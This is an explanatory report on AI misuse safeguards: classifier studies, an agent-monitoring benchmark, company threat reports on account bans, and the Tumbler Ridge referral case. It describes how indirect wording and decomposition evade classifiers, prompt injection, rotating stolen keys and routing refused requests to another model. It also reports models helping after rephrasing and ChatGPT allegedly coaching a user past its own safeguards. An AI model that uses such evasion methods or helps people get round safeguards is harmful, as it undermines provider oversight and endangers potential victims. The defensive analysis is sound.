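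Karne's explanation is that the model and the classifiers both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. As the wording softened, the internal signals associated with harm weakened in the model and in the two classifiers whose internals Karne examined. Karne also took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests and added it to the activations on the indirect ones. With no change to the text, the classifier went from flagging 26% of the indirect requests that the model had answered to flagging all of them. This experiment involved only one classifier, but it is good evidence that wording can determine whether a request is flagged.

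### The arithmetic with a measured overlap

The earlier example of two overlapping layers used invented failure rates. Karne's results allow the same calculation with measured ones.

On the direct versions, the model answered 11% of requests and Qwen3Guard missed 11%. Independent failures would let through

0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 1.2%

or about 8 of the 647. But Qwen3Guard missed 31% of the requests that the model answered, so the share that got past both was

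0.11 × 0.31 ≈ 3.4%

or about 22 requests. The overlap nearly tripled the number of failures. The classifier was still worth having, because without it 71 requests would have succeeded.

The wording of the requests mattered much more than the overlap between the two layers' failures. On the indirect versions, the model answered 53% of requests and Qwen3Guard missed 74% of those, so 39% got past both layers. If the layers had failed independently, 32% would still have got through. A provider that tested these two layers only on plainly worded requests would greatly overestimate its protection.

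Adding another classifier helped little. When each classifier kept its own threshold, the best pair reduced the number missed among the 344 requests from 153 to 108, but flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. Used alone, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 116 when its threshold was lowered to flag the same share of harmless requests. Karne also tried three detectors that read the model's activations, and they missed more of the 344 than any text classifier except Llama Guard 3. Anthropic got better results by combining a probe with a classifier, so the benefit may depend on which detectors a company combines and how it weighs their scores.

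Retraining was more effective. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. On requests kept out of the training, it then caught 89% of the indirect ones that the model answered, up from 24%. But it also wrongly flagged 9% of innocent questions that contain a violent word, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, up from 0.4%.

These results are a warning about open classifiers that read only requests, but they don't establish how well commercial systems work. A classifier that also reads the answer could catch harmful instructions however the user worded the request. In Anthropic's own tests, an input classifier stopped most of the attacks that refusal training let through. Another limitation is that the rewritten requests are synthetic, and nobody outside the companies knows how often people with harmful aims word their requests indirectly.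 The pattern held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, although gpt-oss-safeguard's ratio there fell to 1.0 on indirect requests.

### Harm spread over many steps

Karne tested single requests, but the man who wants to lock a dentist's records could ask for file encryption in one message and a payment notice in another. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) of Oxford tested whether classifiers detect such attacks while an agent is carrying them out. They also included prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes.

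The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts. For the decomposition attacks, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen requests, along with 583 harmless tasks. A Gemma model wrote the agent's replies and made up the results of its tool use. Another set of transcripts mixes harmless requests among the harmful ones. The injection transcripts start from recorded agent runs and continue with the agent either obeying or ignoring the hidden instruction.

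Most earlier tests measured only whether a classifier flagged a harmful transcript, but Pramod and colleagues also measured when. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email. It then collects the passwords that come back and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those two messages counts as well timed. A flag at message 1 is too early because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet, and one at message 71 is too late to stop the theft.

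The researchers tested 17 classifier configurations, most of them general language models with different instructions. The table shows four that used a Gemma model. Their thresholds allowed them to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the classifier judges | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: well timed | Injection: caught | Injection: well timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
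| The intent behind the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, in light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages that a first step picks out | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The second configuration caught the most decomposition attacks of these four but was almost useless against injections. Even its strictest setting flagged 63% of the harmless injection transcripts. The malicious email appears in both harmful and harmless transcripts, so a classifier has to judge whether the agent obeyed it to tell them apart.

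Only 14% to 50% of decomposition attacks were flagged at the right time across the configurations the researchers compared. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps, so the 14% doesn't mean that 86% of attacks would succeed. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points in five configurations. A provider may not mind stopping a criminal early, provided it doesn't also stop too many honest users.

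The allowance for false positives is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 agent sessions are harmful, and a classifier catches 96% of these and flags 10% of the rest. It would raise 96 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. A provider could use those alarms to choose sessions for a more careful check, but blocking every flagged session would interrupt a tenth of the harmless ones. Anthropic's final classifier system refused 0.05% of real traffic, a rate 200 times lower, though it screened for a much narrower range of harm.

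Classifiers also flagged attempts that the agent had refused. Pramod and colleagues altered 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses partway through. With most of the models tested, the configurations that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies in which it refused at the first harmful step. The researchers count these as false positives because the agent did no harm. A provider deciding whether to investigate the user might disagree, since someone who asks for help stealing passwords has shown the same intent whether or not the agent helps.

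The benchmark is probably easier than real misuse. The classifier that read one message at a time caught 78% of the decomposition attacks, which suggests that many of the steps looked suspicious by themselves. One Gemma model wrote all the agent's replies, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to avoid the classifiers. Language models labelled the message where the harm in each decomposition attack began. When two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5% of cases, so some of the timing errors may be errors in the labels.

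Neither study gave the classifiers a user's account history. A provider that has stored earlier conversations may find the rest of a plan there, so it could do better than these results suggest. But the benchmark puts each attack in a single transcript, whereas a real attacker can split one across several accounts. If the man gets his encryption code from one company and his payment notice from another, neither company's logs contain both.

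## Account bans and what the companies' threat reports show

A user can ask again after a chatbot refuses a request, but if the provider closes his account, he first has to regain access. Providers often ban an account after reviewing days or months of its activity, so they can catch plans that no single message reveals. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of these investigations as threat reports. The fullest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

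### From a warning sign to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps: detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, working out who is behind it, banning the accounts, improving the safeguards and sharing the findings.

Companies sometimes detect misuse through outside tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to a Kenyan user who had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and make them sound like the views of ordinary citizens. A research project, All Eyes on Wagner, alerted Anthropic to a Russian propagandist working through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

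Investigators then look at the account as a whole. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recommends studying patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. This mattered in one of Anthropic's fraud cases, where each exchange looked like ordinary role-play when read alone. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged for messages.

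Users often reveal details that help investigators identify them. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location, but named their employers in conversation with Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mentions scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Once a provider knows which organisation is behind an account, it can look for the organisation's other accounts and close them all together.

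Anthropic can warn a user, suspend the account or close it. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, grounds for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported country and other breaches of its terms. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check. The cases in the threat reports end in bans, so they provide little evidence of how well milder measures work.

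After a ban, Anthropic uses what it has learned to detect similar activity. It also passes details to other companies and, when it thinks this is appropriate, to the authorities. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. In other cases the provider has to judge whether to tell the police, a decision that became controversial after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

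### A Russian espionage group

Anthropic banned a group it calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic's findings also fit public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

Before the ban, the attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. They used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

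The group also had AI agents monitor whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. Security companies used to slow spies down by learning to recognise their tools, because the spies then had to write new ones. Here the rewriting took little human work, and the hackers mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.

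Anthropic doesn't mention Claude refusing any requests in this case, so we can't tell whether the safeguards slowed the group down. It also doesn't say how long the group had access or whether the group later returned. The ban took away a tool the group had used to write and repair its software, but the ban could not recover the stolen data or remove malware already on victims' machines. The group may also have been able to connect its automated system to another company's model.

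Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, using hotel Wi-Fi to reach travellers. The report supports Anthropic's account of the operation, but not its estimate of how much Claude contributed.

### Extortion with a victim's key

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless the companies pay. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude. One operator searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside them. Affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

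During their break-ins, the affiliates also stole API keys for AI models. They took the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Because an API key identifies the paying customer, the traffic appeared to come from the key's owner, who also had to pay for it.

A ban works badly against someone using a stolen key. Closing the account would cut off the company whose key was stolen, and cancelling the key would stop the thief only until he used another. Checking customers' identities at sign-up doesn't help either, because the thief is using the account of someone who has already passed the check. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, which his software rotated automatically. Microsoft had already sued over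 the trade in such keys.

Anthropic reports no refusals in the ShinyHunters case. One affiliate claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he extorted. If that is true, some of his requests may have looked just like an honest tester's. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates and contacted victims and the authorities. But the criminals still had the stolen data and could keep demanding money for it.

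### A blocked grant application

In a biology case, the safeguards worked from the start, but the ban did not last. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

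The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic kept investigating and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent their traffic through American servers and used an arrangement under which nobody stored the conversations. Its developers had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

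Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were working on the platform again, using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists could still reach Claude through the channel that had no stored conversations.

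After the ban, the developers made the fallback more reliable. They tested it with prompts that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any of those prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developers presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit papers that emphasised what the altered virus had lost rather than gained.

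Anthropic concluded that protecting advanced biology requires storing data as well as checking users and their institutions. Storing data conflicts with the exemption from data retention that it has given some business customers.

### Moving to another model

The chikungunya platform switched models automatically, but people can also switch manually. OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies.

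At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user submitted described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the organisation's own computers. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately in mid-October, it would have missed this information, but the user would also have lost two weeks of editing help.

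The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with a handful of views, and the most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. These removals may therefore have hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

Operators may also use several models at once for different jobs. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies to its human workers, and another company's model to edit profile pictures. No single provider could have seen the whole operation from its own logs. Anthropic told the other providers what it had found.

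A refusal can limit the help a user gets even if the user moves to another model. Anthropic's classifiers confined a researcher working on bird flu in mammals to two of its weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. He exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that they gave him mainly clerical help, and much less help than its better models would have. If he had switched to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the refusals would have done little more than delay him while he switched.

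Some users get around refusals without leaving the service. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software, but was less consistent when he split the work into small web-development tasks, the decomposition described in the previous section. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to process a police report on potential dissidents, but after the user rephrased the request, it wrote guidance on controlling ten named citizens.

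OpenAI's later reports describe similar operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. When another user asked for a system to monitor critics online, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it, the kind of partial answer that safe completion encourages. OpenAI banned both groups of accounts. Most of the posts it traced to them got little or no attention.

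In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced bans on accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In October, Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that another Russian operation had set up a research centre in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They seem to have written much of its published research themselves, so closing the operation's ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped them from working.

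### The price of a new account

A ban costs someone who can easily open another account little more than the price of the new one. A man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The largest networks of accounts belonged to companies that wanted Claude's answers for distillation. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about 56 per account. Banning 100 of those accounts would have cut Moonshot's capacity by less than 2%.

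This is why Anthropic tries to identify the organisation and ban all its accounts together. But even that may not be enough: when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day.

Providers also try to make it harder for banned users to return. OpenAI banned the Cambodian scammers' accounts and blocked them from registering new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic looks for returning users by their habits, such as an unusual format for requests, since a new email address doesn't change how someone works. A user who learns which habits identified him can change those too, though this takes some time and effort.

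In other cases, the ban came after users had obtained what they wanted. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local computers with a local model, so closing his account stopped further development but not the surveillance. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success. By the time of the ban, the group had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

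### Cases the companies chose

Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases for its reports and that they aren't typical misuse. The reports therefore can't show how common misuse is or what proportion of it the company catches. A group that used Claude carefully enough to escape detection would not appear in them. Anthropic did one search that was more systematic, covering 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm.

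The providers also have interests in how they present these cases. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models, and OpenAI's June report is partly about a campaign against OpenAI. But both companies also report unflattering facts. Anthropic describes failed refusals and a ban that held for only days, and OpenAI acknowledges that many of the operations it exposed reached almost nobody.

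What AI contributed is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same operation without it. OpenAI's February report describes a Russian operator who had ChatGPT write seven short posts in response to one request. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed received 57 on an account with 827. The size of the audience therefore probably mattered far more than the text. AI probably made a larger difference in the hacking cases, where it did much of the technical work.

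Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. Strong safeguards could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Only selected organisations could use Mythos. Fable 5 was publicly available for just over two of the nine months covered, because it was released in June and the government order then took it offline for 19 days. Fable also passes flagged requests to Opus, so misuse that began on Fable might appear in the records as misuse of Opus. Anthropic may also have missed some cases.

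The distillation case does provide some direct evidence that the safeguards worked. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's computer security skills but gave up after the safeguards made its results worse. Its employees then moved the project to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. According to Anthropic, they did so expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

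### Mistaken bans and appeals

A banned user can ask Anthropic to review its decision. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with those from its later transparency reports.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
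| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, so the number rose more than sixteenfold in a year. Much of that increase may come from networks like the ones Alibaba and Moonshot used, in which one organisation can account for thousands of bans. The totals also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, so they aren't a count of dangerous users.

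Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of bans Anthropic issued increased about eightfold, and the number overturned on appeal increased about 25-fold. The figures don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people or became better at correcting them.

They also don't show how many bans were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, because a person with a good case is more likely to appeal than someone running thousands of disposable accounts. But some honest users will have given up without appealing, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected others' appeals.

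No AI Lockout, a users' campaign against wrongful bans, says that ordinary people can appeal only by filling in a form and often get no reply. It also says that a public post sometimes persuades a company to look again, which would favour users with a large following. These are the campaign's own claims, and it has an obvious interest in the subject. Banned Claude users can still log in to download their data, so they don't necessarily lose their past work.

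Some bans are correct under the rules even though nobody has shown that the user meant harm. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and design new molecules from them. His stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could have produced paralysing agents. Anthropic banned him in May 2026 for evading its restrictions on unsupported countries, so it did not have to decide what his research was for. The company says that the people in its biology cases are working scientists and that it does not claim they intended harm. If the venom researcher was telling the truth, he lost a useful tool for medical research, and proving his good intentions would not have made him eligible to use Claude, because he was in an unsupported country.

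## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a banned account that was not reported

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then went to her former school and killed five students aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about violence but had not told the police.

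### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to report her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

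Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users failed to detect. OpenAI found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. That suggests something in the account could have identified her, though O'Leary did not explain how OpenAI linked it to her.

*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices much of British Columbia, confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force after the attack. According to the provincial government, OpenAI did not mention the account at a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting. The day after the meeting, the company asked the province for a contact at the RCMP.

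### What newspapers and plaintiffs add

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI's staff had disagreed about the account. According to a summary of that report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered reporting the account to the police, but has not confirmed who argued for doing so.

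British Columbia's lawsuit against the company goes further, alleging that safety staff recommended calling the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The suit is therefore not independent evidence for the Journal's story.

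What ChatGPT told her is also disputed. Mother Jones reported that the chatbot advised her on getting around its own safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI told a court in December that the plaintiffs were quoting selectively. By OpenAI's count, the chatbot refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

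Both accounts could be true, since a model that refuses 1,800 prompts may still answer others. But OpenAI also told the court that she had complained about newer updates after a string of safe-completion answers, the partial answers that ChatGPT began giving with GPT-5 in August 2025. The count therefore weakens OpenAI's position, because those exchanges must have taken place after the June ban, when ChatGPT was declining her requests again and nobody at the company had noticed that she was back.

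### Credible, imminent, or both

OpenAI described its referral rule in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might tell the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

A threat can be credible without being imminent. Someone may seriously intend to attack a school next year, or may be increasingly considering it without having chosen a day. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so reviewers could have applied the rule correctly in June and still decided not to report her. If so, the rule was as much at fault as the people applying it. Alternatively, they may have misjudged the conversations, as some of their colleagues apparently thought.

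The ban made the rule harder to apply, because OpenAI could no longer see whether her plans were becoming more definite unless it recognised her when she returned. A provider that bans a user loses its best source of information about that person, and if it tells no one, nobody else has that information either.

Harm to others and self-harm are also harder to separate than the 2025 rule implies. Van Rootselaar killed herself after the attack, and a Florida man whom OpenAI reported in 2026 had written about killing his former girlfriend and then himself. A reviewer who saw only the suicidal part of such a plan would have had no grounds to refer it under that rule.

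### What the February letter changed

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing several months earlier to help refine its criteria, and that experts now advise on difficult cases. OpenAI had also made the criteria more flexible, to allow for users who don't mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Its new commitments included a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, more guidance towards local helplines for users in distress, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

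O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account under the new criteria. The basic standard has hardly changed, but reviewers now need less evidence to apply it. In April, OpenAI still described the standard as an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. If an account closed eight months before an attack would now meet it, OpenAI must be interpreting "imminent" much more broadly than before.

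The letter does not say whether OpenAI reviewed the accounts it had banned under the earlier, stricter criteria. If the new criteria were in place before 10 February, as "several months" suggests, such a review might have led OpenAI to report this account to the police in time.

Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". In Ottawa, AI minister Evan Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety staff and said all options were open, including regulating chatbots, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter’s Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026).

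### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell how much the new criteria raised the number. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or which countries they went to. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of these figures.

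OpenAI reports far more users for child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 reports to the clearing house NCMEC, about 700 a day. American law requires online providers to make those reports. An abuse image is also evidence of a crime in itself, whereas a sentence about shooting people might have been written by a novelist.

The Florida case shows a referral working well. A 25-year-old man had spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents passed the chats to the local sheriff, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. When officers visited the woman to check that she was safe, she told them he had been harassing her from one phone number after another, and she had kept screenshots. He pleaded guilty to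 three charges in August and received eight years' probation with no prison time.

The police in that case had a named target and evidence from outside the chats. A second case, in Brazil, is less settled. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI told the Brazilian government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

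The Florida officers also received only the user's side of the conversation. The chatbot's replies can change the meaning of a user's message, because they may show that he was writing a story or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counted two voluntary referrals within six weeks and found no published threshold for either. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the company filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its own staff and offices. Five of the threats appeared in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police the users' identifying details even when its security staff doubted that a threat was credible. A company may reasonably be more cautious when its own employees are at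 risk, but the families in Tumbler Ridge could ask why strangers should get less protection.

### What a lower threshold would cost

After a shooting, it is easy to argue that providers should report more users, because a missed attack can kill eight people and that is far worse than an unpleasant, needless police visit. Police can also combine a provider's report with what they already know. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reported that local officers had been to Van Rootselaar's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also built a game on Roblox, a platform popular with children, that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. Each fact might have meant little on its own, but someone who knew all of them and had read the chats would have had more reason to act.

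Even if the account had been reported, the police might have done nothing, or visited and found no grounds to go further. British Columbia claims in its suit that one telephone call could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but nobody can know whether it would have.

The cost of a lower threshold falls on people who were never going to hurt anyone. They would make up most of those reported, for the same reason that most classifier alarms are false. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict test produces 200 reports, which include four of the ten. A looser test produces 3,000 reports, which include eight. These numbers are invented, but they show what to compare:

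| | Strict test | Looser test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reported | 200 | 3,000 | 2,800 |
| Future attackers among them | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Other people reported | 196 | 2,992 | 2,796 |

Under the looser test, the police visit about 700 more harmless people for each additional attacker. If they stop half of the attackers they hear about, it takes about 1,400 of these visits to prevent one attack. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, but they might not if most of the attacks were fist fights. The right threshold therefore depends on how serious the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

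Whether to report an account also depends on what happens when the police arrive. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that officers who turn up unannounced could distress a young person, according to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, a law firm that sues OpenAI, reasonably asks whether the company's policy considered only the risk of reporting too much. But meeting armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and a visit to a teenager who wrote a violent story may stay in police records.

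Privacy affects safety too. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, warns that users who fear surveillance will censor themselves. Some of them will be people who needed help and might have sought it if ChatGPT had encouraged them. Others will be planning an attack, and will either say nothing or move to an unmonitored model. A provider that reports more users may therefore see fewer warning signs, though no one has measured the size of this effect well.

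Staff time limits what any threshold can achieve. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews. If OpenAI made its automated systems more sensitive without hiring more reviewers, each case would get less attention, and reviewers might miss more serious cases.

A provider can also act without involving the police. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that repeated endings could lead to a temporary suspension. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their child's account over violence. A parent can then take a worrying message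 seriously without it leading to a police record. The alert helps only if the family has linked the accounts, and a suspended user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

### What a therapist knows

Therapists faced the same choice decades earlier. In the 1960s, a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

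In a motion filed on 7 December, OpenAI argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person.

A therapist has met the patient and knows his name, his history and usually his address. She can ask whether he owns a gun, whether he means what he says and what has stopped him so far, and she is trained to judge his answers. She can see him again next week or try to have him admitted to hospital. An OpenAI reviewer has the text and some account details that may be false, and cannot ask the user questions. The user might be testing the chatbot, writing fiction or sharing the account with a brother.

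OpenAI also deals with far more people than a therapist does. A therapist with 50 patients may face a serious threat a few times in a career. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI's reviewers face possible threats every day. If they followed the same standard as a therapist, they would be contacting the police constantly.

In some respects, however, the provider knows more than a therapist. It has an exact record of what the user wrote, at any hour and over many months, while a therapist relies on notes from a weekly appointment. People may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a therapist. And OpenAI employs people to review violent conversations, so it can't claim it had no means of judging them. These facts support a narrower duty that would begin only once a human reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the danger is real.

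Even a therapist's duty might not have covered this case. As OpenAI describes it, that duty depends on a threat to a readily identifiable person, and nothing made public so far shows that Van Rootselaar had named a victim by June 2025. Her conversations may settle this when they become public. A report also may not be enough, since the psychologist in the Tarasoff case called the police and the killing still happened.

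### The lawsuits

OpenAI already faced lawsuits over deaths allegedly linked to ChatGPT. In August 2025, the law firm Edelson sued on behalf of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages but that the company took no meaningful action. Edelson later sued OpenAI for the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son allegedly killed her and then himself. That complaint alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions for months.

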